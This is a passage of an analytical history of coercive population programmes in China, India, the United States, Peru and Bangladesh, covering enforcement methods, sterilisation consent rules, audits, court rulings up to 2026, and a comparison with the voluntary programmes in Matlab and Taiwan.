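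White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, describes how officials enforced the policy. Every couple needed an official permit to have a child. Women of childbearing age had regular gynaecological examinations, monthly in many cities, so that officials could find unauthorised pregnancies early. A city woman who had an unauthorised second child could lose her job. In the villages, officials berated women at meetings until they gave in, and medical teams arrived without warning to catch women who were hiding. In the worst cases, officials forced women onto trucks and took them to the township headquarters for an abortion, a sterilisation or an IUD.

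The health ministry counted 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions in 1983, besides the 20.7 million sterilisations. The sterilisations averaged about 57,000 a day over the year, a pace that India reached only in September 1976. Local quotas led officials to sterilise many women who had long since finished having children and were already using another method. These operations counted towards the quota but prevented few births, if any.

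Villagers resisted the one-child limit. Some bribed officials to accept a newborn as adopted, and enraged relatives sometimes beat or killed members of the birth-control teams. Because a son was a rural couple's only dependable support in old age, the limit also led to many killings of newborn girls. In 1984 the leadership began to let rural couples whose first child was a daughter have a second child, to try for a son.

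In the middle of this campaign, the United Nations gave its first Population Award to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth-planning commission. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar praised both governments for the scale of their efforts. Theodore Schultz, a Nobel laureate in economics who had advised on the award, protested and dissociated himself from it.

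The award committee chose the winners before the totals for 1983 existed. But India had already held a public inquiry and an election over forced sterilisation, and the American anthropologist Steven Mosher had described officials in Guangdong confining dozens of pregnant women until they consented to abortions. The United Nations population fund helped pay for both countries' programmes and also ran the award's secretariat, so it had little reason to look for evidence against the winners.

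### Two children in Yicheng

In the spring of 1984 Liang Zhongtang proposed letting couples have two children instead of one, provided they married later and waited longer between births. The next year Shanxi's government let him try it in Yicheng, a farming county. A rural woman there could have her first child at 24 and her second at 30 if she and her husband had married three years later than the law required. Much of the compulsion remained, since she still needed a permit and the couple had to accept sterilisation after the second child.

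Song's reasoning implied that a second child for everyone would be dangerous. Yicheng let rural families have a second child. According to China Daily (2013), its share of Shanxi's population still fell from 1 percent in 1982 to 0.87 percent in 2010, and more than 10,000 of those families chose not to have a second child.

Yicheng's birth rate was already low before the trial, so a simple comparison with its neighbours could mislead. In *Too early or too late*, Qin and Wang (2017) instead compared Yicheng with a group of five other Shanxi counties and districts, weighted so that their joint birth rate closely matched Yicheng's from 1972 to 1984. They found no clear difference up to 1990, probably because officials enforced both rules loosely. Yicheng had 2.35 more births per thousand people than the comparison group in 2000 and 1.97 more in 2010. When they repeated the analysis for each of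 the other counties as though it had held the trial, about 96 percent of those counties showed a smaller gap than Yicheng's in 2000. The effect is therefore probably real, but the estimate may be too high because the comparison group was much more urban.

Qin and Wang call this effect limited, though it would still have meant some 3 million extra births across China in 2000, on top of about 18 million. That is far from a population explosion, and the leadership could have had the evidence by the end of the 1980s if it had wanted it. About a dozen other counties began similar trials, but most had to give them up within a few years. Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* reports that Liang, by then retired, was not much cheered when the one-child policy ended. He wanted the government to abolish compulsory limits altogether.

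### Four hundred million births

The Chinese government says the policy prevented 400 million births, and at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit it presented this as a contribution to the world. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the number to a study for the birth-planning commission in the late 1990s. The study's analysts drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. They counted the difference between the births this line predicted and the actual births, 338 million, as births prevented. Officials later moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the earlier campaign, and raised the total to 400 million.

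Whyte, Wang and Cai have three objections to the straight-line projection of Chinese birth rates. Birth rates fell in most poor countries after 1970, so the projection was unrealistic. At least 70 percent of the fall in Chinese fertility came before the one-child policy. Incomes, schooling and cities also grew fast after 1978, which would have lowered births anyway. To test the projection, they used sixteen countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits on births, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea.

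| Births per thousand people in 1990 | |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1950–70 | 29.7 |
| Average of the sixteen countries | 26.6 |
| China | 21.1 |

The comparison removes only about a third of the supposed effect for that year, so Whyte, Wang and Cai's own figures do not justify calling the official claim "entirely bogus". A demographer who extended the same sixteen-country comparison to 2015 concluded that China would have had 520 million more people without its birth limits since 1971, and attributed 400 million of them to the one-child period. A comparison with Vietnam, which had its own two-child programme, gave a total of 360 million. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) replied that such projections depend on their assumptions. The crucial assumption is how fast births would have fallen without the limits during one of the fastest economic expansions in history, which cannot be determined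 from any other country's experience.

Yicheng county provides a different check. If replacing the one-child rule with Liang's limit had added two births per thousand people every year, China would have had around 80 million more births over 35 years. This is a large extrapolation from one county, and it doesn't estimate births in a China with no limits at all. Still, it suggests that the step from two children to one, which caused so much of the suffering, accounted for a fairly small part of the total reduction in births.

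Whyte, Wang and Cai think that compulsion was the main reason fertility fell in China during the 1970s, and few poor farming countries have had a comparable fall. The case against the one-child policy is that the government turned to much harsher measures after most of the fall had happened, while South Korea and other neighbours reached equally low fertility through economic growth and voluntary family planning.

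### Why the policy lasted

India's Emergency ended after 21 months because Indira Gandhi called an election and lost it, whereas Chinese villagers could not vote their leaders out. Their resistance did win the concession of 1984, but the leadership could reverse it, and tightened enforcement again after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Officials destroyed crops and houses, and held elderly relatives until a family paid its fine or a pregnant woman agreed to an abortion.

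By then every local official's career depended partly on enforcement. Under a "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or a post however well the local economy was doing. Such threats became routine in China, whereas India's officials had faced similar ones for less than a year. China also had a large birth-planning bureaucracy that existed only to enforce the limits. *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, a Chinese article on the policy's origins, says that officials had remained fond of the rule for more than twenty years. The government merged the birth-planning commission into the health ministry in March 2013 and announced that November that couples could have two children if either partner was an only child. The change may have followed the merger by coincidence, but that order would be expected if the commission had been defending its own work.

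Fines gave local governments another reason to keep enforcing the policy. In 2013 a lawyer, Wu Youshui, asked China's provinces how much they had collected the year before in "social maintenance fees", the charge for an unauthorised child. The 24 that answered had collected about 20 billion yuan in total, more than $3 billion. The fines alone probably did not keep the policy in place, since the national leadership could easily have replaced that revenue. But counties that relied on fines for part of their income had little reason to report that the limits were no longer needed.

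Quotas also made birth data unreliable. Village officials hid births to protect themselves, and their superiors seldom investigated because a bad result would reflect on them too. The 1990 census revealed some of the hidden children. After that, leaders had grounds to suspect that any report of very low fertility was false, even when it was true. Critics found it hard to reach the public. Yi Fuxian's book against the policy was published in Hong Kong in 2007 but not in mainland China until 2013. Zuo Xuejin, a demographer in Shanghai who had raised the alarm years earlier, said that people who had worried about overpopulation for so long could hardly believe in rapid decline.

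Song never changed his mind. In 2010 he wrote that China had defused its population explosion, and he expected the population to start shrinking only after 2035, but it started in 2022. The government now wants couples to have three children and allocated about 100 billion yuan to childcare subsidies in 2025. Births that year fell by 17 percent to 7.92 million, the fewest since records began in 1949, according to China Leadership Monitor.

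## Consent rules in the United States and quotas in Peru

Indian villagers in 1976 and Chinese villagers for decades afterwards had almost nobody outside their country's programme who could enforce rules to protect them. American patients got written protections in 1974 and stricter ones in 1978. Peru endorsed an international agreement against quotas in 1994, but within two years it gave its health workers quotas.

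### The Relf sisters

On 14 June 1973 doctors in Montgomery, Alabama, sterilised Minnie Lee Relf, who was 14, and her sister Mary Alice, who was 12. The family lived on welfare, and their mother could not read or write. According to a news report from the time reproduced by Who Built America?, staff at a federally funded family planning agency told her that the girls would get birth control injections, and she signed the consent form with an X. A third sister, Katie, escaped the operation by locking herself in her room.

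The girls' father sued, and other women soon came forward. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Sterilization Abuse* tells the story from the side of the family's lawyers. A federal judge in Washington, Gerhard Gesell, heard the case together with one from the National Welfare Rights Organization, which had 125,000 members.

Gesell (1974), in *Relf v. Weinberger*, found that federal programmes had recently paid to sterilise 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year. This figure includes many people who probably wanted the operation. About 2,000 to 3,000 patients a year were under 21, and fewer than 300 were under 18. Gesell could not say how many patients had agreed under pressure, but nobody disputed the evidence that some had. Doctors and officials had threatened to take away their welfare benefits, most often when a woman on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, was about to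 give birth. One doctor refused to treat a woman unless she let him tie her tubes after the delivery.

Federal law already said that nobody had to accept family planning to qualify for other help, but no one checked what doctors told their patients. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which paid for the operations, had no specific rules on sterilisation until the Relf case made the news. The rules it then drafted would have let doctors sterilise some children with the approval of a committee and, in some cases, a court.

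Gesell blocked those parts. He barred the use of federal family planning money to sterilise anyone who could not legally consent. He also ordered staff to tell every patient aloud, at the start, that they would not lose any benefits by refusing, and required the same statement at the top of the consent form.

Gesell based his judgment on the law Congress had written and did not decide whether the constitution would allow compulsory sterilisation. He mentioned "the specter of overpopulation" and said that it was for Congress to decide whether to limit births by such means. A later Congress that shared Ehrlich's fears could therefore have tried to change the law.

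### Enforcing the order

HEW issued interim rules in April 1974 that required a 72-hour wait between consent and the operation. It also kept a ban on paying for non-emergency sterilisations of anyone under 21. The following year it asked Gesell to accept a more complicated system of interviews and committees. He refused, partly because HEW lacked the money to monitor individual decisions and was struggling to enforce "even the simplest safeguards", as he wrote in *Memorandum on Remand*.

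In September 1977 an appeals court set aside Gesell's orders without deciding whether he had been right, because HEW had dropped the rules he struck down and promised to write new ones (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Relf v. Weinberger* (1977)). The interim rules stayed in force, but for more than a year patients had to rely on the department's promise to keep them in place.

### The Indian Health Service audit

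Senator James Abourezk of South Dakota asked Congress's auditors to look at the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that ran hospitals for Native Americans. Their report, GAO's *Investigation of Allegations Concerning Indian Health Service* (1976), covered four of the agency's twelve regions. The agency's records showed 3,406 sterilisation procedures on women in those regions in fiscal years 1973 to 1976. Outside doctors and hospitals working under contract performed 1,024 of them.

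The total includes operations for medical reasons, such as removing a diseased womb, because the records did not separate these from operations meant to prevent pregnancy. About 3,000 of the procedures were on women aged 15 to 44, roughly 6 percent of the women of that age in the four regions.

The auditors examined the paperwork for 113 voluntary sterilisations performed between April and September 1975. Every file had a consent form, but none fully met HEW's rules. In 91 cases staff had used a form intended for medically necessary operations, which lacked the warning about benefits. In 13 cases less than 72 hours had passed between the signature and the surgery. The agency itself had identified 36 breaches of the ban on sterilising people under 21, including 13 after it sent its regional directors the April 1974 rules. Contracts with outside doctors did not mention the rules.

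None of this shows how many women had agreed freely. GAO interviewed no patients, because recent research had found that people have poor memory of what a doctor told them four to six months earlier. That is a fair reason to doubt what patients recall of a medical explanation, but a much weaker reason not to ask women whether anyone had threatened them, since they would be far more likely to remember a threat.

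Later accounts have overstated the audit's findings. The National Library of Medicine's *Government admits unauthorized sterilization of Indian Women* says the agency sterilised all 3,406 women without their permission, which the auditors did not find. It also cites research by Connie Pinkerman-Uri, a Choctaw and Cherokee doctor, who estimated that one Native American woman in four had been sterilised without consent. An audit of four regions over four years cannot confirm or refute a national estimate. Critics at the time complained, with better reason, that the auditors had left out whole states, including Montana, where a Native American campaigner wanted an investigation (Religion Online's *And Then There Were None*).

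### The 1978 rules

HEW published its permanent rules for sterilisations paid for with federal money on 8 November 1978. The table summarises them as they appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of Persons in Federally Assisted Family Planning Projects* (2000).

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Minimum age | The patient must be at least 21 when consenting |
| Excluded patients | Anyone whom a court has declared mentally incompetent, prisoners, and patients confined in mental hospitals |
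| Waiting period | 30 to 180 days between consent and the operation |
| Exceptions to the wait | 72 hours after a premature birth or in emergency abdominal surgery; before a premature birth, the woman must have consented at least 30 days ahead of her due date |
| Barred settings | Staff may not take consent during labour or childbirth, from anyone seeking or having an abortion, or from anyone affected by alcohol or drugs |
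| Explanation | Staff must explain aloud the procedure, its risks and benefits, its permanence, the alternatives, and the right to refuse without losing benefits, with an interpreter if necessary |
| Consent form | The warning about benefits appears at the top; the patient, any interpreter, the person taking consent and the surgeon all sign and date it |
| Hysterectomy | No removal of the womb for the purpose of sterilisation |
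| Payment | No federal money without documents showing that staff followed the rules |

The ban on taking consent during labour addressed a common abuse. In Los Angeles, Mexican-American women sued the county hospital, saying that staff had pressed them to sign consent forms while they were giving birth. They lost in 1978, in a trial whose outcome depended largely on what the doctors had believed the women wanted. Under the new rules, a federal auditor could reject such a consent by checking the dates and times in the file, without having to establish what anyone had believed.

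The surgeon's signature also mattered because it made a particular doctor answerable for the statement that the patient had agreed voluntarily. The age limit and the 30-day wait are still in force, according to *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### Whether hospitals complied

At first many hospitals ignored the rules. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, surveyed more than 80 teaching hospitals in 1979 and found that 70 percent were still breaking the 1974 requirements (Jones, *Women Under the Knife*, 1981). In Massachusetts, a Medicaid official said that staff had mishandled the paperwork for some 60 percent of hysterectomies between July 1980 and March 1981. In Pennsylvania, however, auditors found no flagrant abuse and the controls seemed to be working, though the auditors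 thought HEW was too lax about the forms that states used (GAO, *Observations on HEW's Controls over Sterilizations in Region III*, 1978).

Refusing to pay was a stronger tool for the federal government than sending out instructions. Texas had let the company that processed its Medicaid claims pay for sterilisations without seeing the consent forms. After federal auditors objected, the state agreed to check a random sample of 292 claims from 1973 to 1976. The federal government rejected 108 of them, or 37 percent, and took back $1.49 million, the same share of all it had paid Texas for such operations.

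In 29 of those 108 cases, the doctor had not answered the state's letters. If those 29 are left out, the failure rate is 30 percent. Texas argued that the doctors' silence proved nothing, but the HHS Departmental Appeals Board ruled in *Texas Department of Human Resources* (1982) that the state had to document its claims, and upheld the whole penalty. A missing form does not prove that a woman was unwilling, but the penalty gave Texas a reason to demand the forms, and it began requiring a copy with each bill.

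Reliable figures for recent compliance are scarce. Federal auditors found that 11 of 173 sampled New York hospital claims from 2000 to 2005 lacked a properly completed form (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Review of Inpatient Hospital Claims Billed as Family Planning Services*, 2009). Most of the sampled claims were unrelated to family planning, so the result does not give a compliance rate for sterilisations.

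The federal rules did not cover sterilisations in California's prisons because the state paid for the operations itself. Since 1994, California had required state medical officials to approve each prisoner's sterilisation, but prison doctors often did not seek this approval, according to California Healthline's *State Audit Uncovers Illegal Inmate Sterilizations in Recent Years*. The California State Auditor counted 144 women who had their tubes tied between 2005 and 2013, and found faults in the consent process for 39 of them, including missing doctors' signatures and possible breaches of the waiting period. Legislators ordered the audit only after journalists at the Center for Investigative Reporting had interviewed former prisoners. California banned sterilisation for birth control in its prisons in 2014, and in 2021 it created a compensation scheme that covers these women.

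### Women who wanted the operation

The protections also stop some women from having an operation they want. In 1977 a woman went to court because the age limit prevented her from being sterilised, although her obstetrician and psychiatrist supported her and considered her competent to decide (*Memorandum of Decision*). Kenneth Edelin, head of obstetrics at Boston City Hospital, told Jones in 1981 that the 30-day wait punished the victim. He gave the example of a poor woman, three months pregnant, who wants an abortion and a sterilisation in one operation but would have to wait a month and risk a later, more dangerous abortion. Edelin wanted the government to fine abusive doctors or take away their licences instead.

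Doctors make much the same case today. A woman with private insurance can decide to have her tubes tied shortly before she gives birth, but a woman on Medicaid who did not sign the form 30 days earlier, or who has lost her copy, usually has to go home without the operation. Operating rooms are also often full, and Catholic hospitals generally refuse to do the procedure. Thurman and Janecek followed women at a Texas hospital and reported in 2010 that 47 percent of those whose request for sterilization after childbirth went unmet were pregnant again within a year, about twice the share among women who had not asked.

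Supporters of the 30-day wait cite the history of abuse, and California's prisons as evidence that it has not ended. A shorter wait, with the same ban on taking consent during labour, might protect most women with less burden. Hardly anyone has measured how much coercion the extra weeks prevent, so choosing 30 days over three is still mainly a matter of judgement.

### Cairo and the return of quotas

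In September 1994, delegates from 179 governments met in Cairo for a United Nations conference on population. Women's health advocates had far more influence there than they had in Bucharest twenty years earlier. Adrienne Germain, who had helped write Rockefeller's 1974 speech, was now in the American delegation. The delegates adopted a programme stating that coercion had no part in family planning. Governments could still have goals for population growth, but they should not pass these on to clinic staff "in the form of targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients."

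This was the clearest international rejection yet of the system that India and China had used. But the Cairo programme was not a treaty, and it gave no international body the job of inspecting clinics or hearing complaints.

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, adopted much of the Cairo language. In September 1995 his government legalised sterilisation as a method of family planning, and he told the United Nations women's conference in Beijing that poor women should have the same choices as rich ones. Many Peruvian women wanted contraception, and the Catholic bishops had long opposed it.

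The health ministry then set yearly targets for sterilisations and divided them among regions and clinics. Many health workers were on short contracts and feared losing their jobs if they fell behind. They went from house to house in poor and Indigenous areas, held festivals to recruit women, and sometimes offered food or threatened penalties. Some women who spoke only Quechua signed forms written in Spanish.

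The office of Peru's ombudsman later compiled the ministry's figures for operations on women.

| Year | Women sterilised |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 81,762 |
| 1997 | 109,689 |
| 1998 | 25,995 |
| 1999 | 26,788 |
| 2000 | 16,640 |
| 2001 | 11,154 |

These add up to 272,028. Writers often give this total for 1996–2000, but it also includes 2001. Doctors also sterilised about 22,000 men. As with the American figures, nobody knows how many of these people freely agreed. Seventy percent of the operations on women took place in the first two years, when the pressure from quotas was greatest.

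### How the campaign came to light

Giulia Tamayo, a lawyer working with Peruvian women's organisations, began collecting testimony in 1996 and obtained official documents that mentioned targets. Hilaria Supa, a peasant leader, organised women in the Cusco region who had been sterilised. Exposing the campaign was awkward for feminists because many had supported Fujimori against the bishops, and the scandal was bound to help people who opposed all modern contraception.

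Their evidence reached Peru's ombudsman, Jorge Santistevan, who did not answer to the health ministry. The 1993 constitution had created his office, and Congress elected the ombudsman. He could demand information from any part of the state and publish his findings, but he could not punish anyone or overrule a minister. In January 1998 Santistevan reported on a first group of complaints and called for an end to the campaigns and targets. By then Peruvian newspapers were covering the story, and in February a committee of the U.S. Congress held a hearing on it.

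In March the ministry agreed to stop the campaigns, tell staff that they had no targets, and introduce two counselling sessions and a 72-hour wait. Sterilisations of women fell by 76 percent from 1997 to 1998. The ombudsman, the press and the Americans all intervened within a few months of one another, so their effects cannot be separated, but the fall suggests that the quotas, more than women's own demand, had produced the earlier numbers.

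Health workers repeatedly visited Mamérita Mestanza, a peasant from the Cajamarca region with seven children, and claimed that couples with more than five children faced a fine and prison. She gave in and was sterilized on 27 March 1998, weeks after the ministry promised reform. She became ill, the clinic refused her family's pleas for help, and she died nine days after the operation.

### What the donors did

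The United States was a large donor to family planning in Peru, and the United Nations Population Fund also supported the national programme. USAID said none of its money had paid for the sterilisation campaigns, and it pressed the ministry for the changes of March 1998. But American money helped maintain the wider health system, and the quotas had been operating for about two years before the hearing.

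Congress responded in October 1998 with the Tiahrt Amendment, named after Todd Tiahrt, a Republican congressman from Kansas. It covers family planning projects that receive American aid. Providers may not work under quotas for births, for clients or for any particular method, although planners may estimate how many supplies they need. Projects may not pay people to accept contraception, or pay staff for reaching a target. They may not withhold other benefits from someone who refuses, and they must explain the risks of the chosen method in terms the client can understand. They may provide experimental methods only within a scientific study.

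The ban on payments would have made it much harder for USAID to defend its programme in Bangladesh, as it once had, by calling the money and saris compensation. USAID must tell Congress within 60 days of finding a violation or, for the rule on information, a pattern of violations. But USAID itself decides whether there has been a violation, in projects it has chosen and funded. The amendment also cannot explain why Peru's drive collapsed, because it became law only late in 1998.

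### Files and witnesses

An outsider could check some of these protections much more easily than others. An auditor in Washington could see years later that a doctor had waited two days instead of three, or that a form lacked a signature. The only record of the oral warning about benefits, which Gesell considered essential, was a signed statement that somebody had given it. All 113 Native American patients had consent forms on file, but the auditors still could not tell whether any of the patients had been threatened.

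Peru's ombudsman worked in the opposite direction, with staff starting from women's complaints and then looking for documents about what had happened to them. They uncovered threats and quotas, which no clinic would record on a consent form. But the complaints could not show how common the abuse was, since many women lived far from any office or were afraid to speak. The American auditors could have looked for both abuse and how common it was by interviewing a random sample of patients, but they chose not to.

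The American consent rules applied only to sterilizations paid for with federal money. They covered a woman on Medicaid in Texas but not a woman sterilized at state expense in a California prison. In Peru, the ombudsman could examine any public clinic, regardless of who had paid for it.

### Thirty years in the courts

In a 2003 settlement, Peru admitted responsibility for Mestanza's death, paid her family compensation and promised to punish those responsible. Prosecutors opened and shelved the wider criminal case several times over the next two decades. Fujimori died in September 2024 without standing trial for the sterilisations.

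The next month the United Nations committee on women's rights ruled on a complaint from five women sterilised in 1996 and 1997. It found that the policy amounted to violence and discrimination against women, particularly poor, rural and Indigenous women. It told Peru to investigate faster and set up a full reparations programme, but it cannot force a government to comply.

Celia Ramos, a mother of three from the Piura region, went to a rural health post for a sterilization operation in July 1997, suffered a severe reaction and died later that month. Her family's case reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Peru. At the hearing in May 2025, the two sides disputed whether she had consented, and an expert for the family said her operation was part of a systematic, bureaucratic policy (*Forced Sterilizations on Trial*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). The court announced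 its judgment against Peru on 5 March 2026 (*The Celia Ramos Ruling and the Long Fight for Justice in Peru*, Carranza Ko, 2026).

The judges found that health workers had pressured Ramos, and that the state had violated her rights to life, health, information and equality, among others (PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights finds Peru responsible for death* (2026)). It was the court's first ruling on the Peruvian programme. The Center for Reproductive Rights, one of the groups that brought the case, says the ruling requires particular rigour about consent for sterilisation (*Inter-American Court Finds Peru Guilty of Forced Sterilization* (2026)). The court ordered Peru to pay reparations, investigate the death and punish those responsible (Mantilla's *Treinta años esperando justicia* (2026)).

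Peruvian prosecutors had meanwhile begun a new preliminary investigation covering more than 4,000 women. Its deadline passed in October 2026 without a decision, according to CEJIL's *Organizaciones alertan de impunidad contra más de 4 mil víctimas* (2026). By 4 November they had closed it, saying too much time had passed since the crimes. Amnesty International USA's *Peru* (2026) called the closure an affront to thousands of victims of a crime against humanity, a category that international law exempts from time limits. The women and their lawyers have challenged the decision in Peru and abroad (Jara, 2026, *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*). In early December the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Peru to reopen the investigation (Eljuri, 2026, *Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*).

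## What separated coercion from voluntary family planning

India had sterilisation targets for ten years before its officials began to use force on a large scale. Taiwan also had targets and was under martial law until 1987, but its officials did not round people up for operations. The table compares five programmes in which officials or doctors coerced people with two that did not use mass force despite high alarm: Taiwan's programme and an experiment in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh.

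| Programme | Alarm | Outside money | Quotas | Courts and press | Main means | Could people refuse? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1976–77 | Strong | Yes | Yes, with penalties for staff | Suspended or censored | Sterilisation | Often only by losing pay, rations or housing; sometimes not at all | Election |
| China, 1980–2015 | Strong | Some | Yes, with penalties for staff | Never independent | IUDs, sterilisation, abortion | Only with fines or job loss; sometimes not at all | Leaders' decision |
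| Bangladesh, sterilisation in the 1980s | Strong | Most of it | Yes | Martial law, 1982–86 | Sterilisation | Usually, but some destitute women lost relief wheat | American money for the payments stopped; the payments went on |
| Peru, 1996–98 | Moderate | For the wider programme | Yes, with penalties for staff | Weak courts, active press and ombudsman | Sterilisation | Often only in the face of threats | Ombudsman, press and US Congress |
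| United States, before the 1978 rules | Moderate | No | None known | Open | Sterilisation | Yes in law, but some doctors threatened patients' benefits | Lawsuit and federal rules |
| Matlab, from 1977 | Strong | Yes | None reported | Martial law until 1979 | Pills and injections | Yes | Government copied it |
| Taiwan, from 1964 | Strong | Yes | Targets for IUDs | Martial law until 1987 | IUDs | Yes | Faded as births fell |

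Seven cases support only limited conclusions, because six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways and these programmes cover at most seven. The cases are also not independent, since some of the same donors and advisers worked in several of the countries. But one clear exception can show that a feature was not enough to produce coercion, or was not necessary for it.

### Which features mattered

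Alarm and outside money were common in the voluntary programmes too, so neither was enough to cause coercion. Coercion did not require outside money either, since American taxpayers paid for the sterilisations that Gesell investigated. Whether it required alarm is harder to judge. Fujimori talked about poverty and women's rights more than famine, and the American doctors who threatened women on welfare may have been thinking of the cost of welfare. Alarm probably mattered most in India and China, where it gave leaders a reason to treat one couple's refusal as a danger to everybody else.

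All four programmes that pressed large numbers of poor people into sterilisation had quotas. Coercion also happened on a smaller scale in the United States, without any known quota. Quotas did not always lead to coercion, as Taiwan and India's own first decade show. Indonesia's family planning programme also set targets in the 1970s, and village heads pressured reluctant couples, but outright coercion seems to have been rare.

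In 1976 India greatly increased the penalties for missing a quota. Officials in India, China and Peru could lose promotions or their jobs for missing quotas that depended on what happened to other people's bodies. Of the features in the table, a quota with a personal penalty for officials best separates mass coercion from the other cases, though with so few cases some other difference could be responsible.

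Coercion did not require censorship or closed courts, since it happened in the United States, where the press and courts were open. Those conditions did not always lead to coercion either, since the voluntary programmes in Taiwan and Matlab began under martial law. But censorship and closed courts probably affected how long abuse lasted. Judge Gesell ruled within nine months of the Relf sisters' operation, and Peru's campaign lasted about two years at full strength, while China's birth limits lasted 35 years.

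Sterilisation was the main method in four of the five coercive programmes, and the fifth, China's, also used it heavily. It makes coercion easier but does not produce it by itself, since millions of people choose it freely. An official needs to persuade or force a man for only one afternoon, whereas a woman who takes the pill under pressure can stop the next day. IUDs and implants fall in between, because a woman usually needs a health worker to remove them and the health worker can refuse.

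The one feature that all five coercive programmes more or less share is that the people carrying them out controlled something a person would lose by refusing. Indian officials controlled ration cards, Bangladeshi officials controlled relief wheat, Chinese officials controlled the household register, and American doctors controlled medical care. Peruvian health workers had less to withhold, and some invented a fine and a prison sentence for refusing instead. This kind of control can exist without a dictatorship or a quota. Asking who had it is more useful than asking whether people could refuse, because the ability to refuse is close to the definition of a voluntary programme and so cannot explain why a programme was voluntary.

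### The Matlab experiment

In the early 1970s, Bangladesh went through a cyclone, a war and a famine. *The geopolitics of bare life in 1970s' Bangladesh* (2021) describes how both talk of triage and a humanitarian wish to help influenced foreign views of the country. Few places seemed less likely to accept small families than Matlab, which was poor, flood-prone, religiously conservative and reached mainly by boat. An international research institute had been testing cholera vaccines there since 1963, and its staff recorded every birth and death, so they could measure the effect of a family planning programme.

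Their first attempt failed. Starting in 1975, elderly village midwives, most of them illiterate, handed out free pills and condoms. Contraceptive use rose from 1 to 18 percent of married couples in three months, then fell back within a year. Joshi and Schultz (2007) note in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development* that nobody had trained the midwives to deal with side effects or suggest another method.

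The institute began again in October 1977, in an area of 149 villages and about 180,000 people. Seventy villages got the new service and the rest kept the ordinary government one. The new workers were married women from the villages, usually from influential families, who had at least eight years of schooling and had used contraception themselves. They visited each married woman about every two weeks and offered pills, condoms, foam tablets or injections, and later IUDs. They referred women who wanted sterilisation to a clinic. From 1982 they also brought vaccines, treatment for diarrhoea and care during pregnancy, at first to half of the programme villages.

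The results below come from *Supply and Demand Factors in the Fertility Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh* (Van Ginneken and Razzaque, 2003). Contraceptive use is the share of married women aged 15 to 49 who use contraception.

| | Programme villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use, 1984 | 38% | 16% |
| Contraceptive use, 1990 | 58% | 28% |
| Contraceptive use, 1996 | 69% | 47% |
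| Children per woman, 1977 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Children per woman, 1979 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Children per woman, 1991 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Fertility in the programme villages fell by more than one and a half children per woman in about two years, without force and apparently without penalties for refusing. Singh and Vincent found no fall in fertility from India's 8 million sterilisations.

The programme caused only part of the decline. Between 1977 and 1991 fertility fell by 3.5 children per woman in the programme villages and by 2.6 in the others, so the extra service accounts for a drop of roughly 0.9. The comparison villages had government family planning too, and schooling was improving in both areas. The institute had chosen the programme villages in blocks rather than at random, and fertility there was already slightly lower. Joshi and Schultz allowed for this by comparing each village with itself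 before the programme, and put the effect at about 15 percent by 1982. In *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health* (2013), they raised the estimate to about 17 percent.

In 1984, half the married women in the programme villages wanted no more children, as did 52 percent in the other villages. Among these women, 48 percent in the programme villages were using contraception, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. This is evidence against Kingsley Davis's view that clinics could do little where couples wanted large families, since many women in one of the world's poorest places already wanted to stop having children. But Davis was partly right, because fertility in the programme villages stayed at around three children per woman in the 1990s, still above the level that would end population growth.

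Other research suggests that Matlab's benefits were more limited. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* stresses that women got health care as well as contraceptives from the start, so the result cannot be credited to contraceptives alone. In *Thirty-five years later*, Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021) followed 1,820 women until 2012. Those from programme villages had 0.5 to 0.7 fewer children each, but were no richer and in slightly worse health, partly because more of them had become overweight. Across many countries, Miller and Babiarz attribute about 4 to 20 percent of the fall in fertility to family planning programmes, counting only the studies that found an effect.

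Schultz (1972), in *Effectiveness Evaluation of Family Planning*, used Taiwan's programme to show that the quantity of services supplied can be a poor guide to their effect on births. Quotas reward the number of procedures, so they may not even measure progress towards lower fertility.

### Two programmes in one country

Bangladesh's health officials at first rejected the Matlab results. Their own field workers were men kept on from a smallpox campaign, and civil service rules protected their jobs. *Bugs in the Bed* (Phillips, MacLeod and Kachur, 2021) reports that the ministry agreed to a trial in ordinary districts under its own supervision, and that contraceptive use rose there as well. A World Bank loan then paid for 28,000 women workers across the country, while the men kept their jobs but mostly had little to do.

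In the same decade the government was paying poor women to be sterilised. The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning program under fire in Bangladesh* describes the national quotas behind these payments and a five-year plan worth $270 million. The scale of the abuse is still in dispute. Karen Hardee and her co-authors portrayed Hartmann and Standing, who had reported that relief wheat was being withheld, as opponents of family planning. Hartmann and Standing protested in *Coercive Sterilization*. Hardee's group corrected the wording and conceded that there had been "grounds for concern about coercion in Bangladesh", especially over payments to providers.

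This is the closest comparison available because the country, decade and fear of overpopulation were the same. The Matlab workers offered a choice of methods and kept visiting, whereas the recruiters earned a fee for one operation and had no reason to return. The comparison is imperfect because Matlab had far more staff and supervision per village. But it suggests that alarm and foreign money can support either kind of programme, depending on what the workers are paid to do.

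### Emergency powers in other countries

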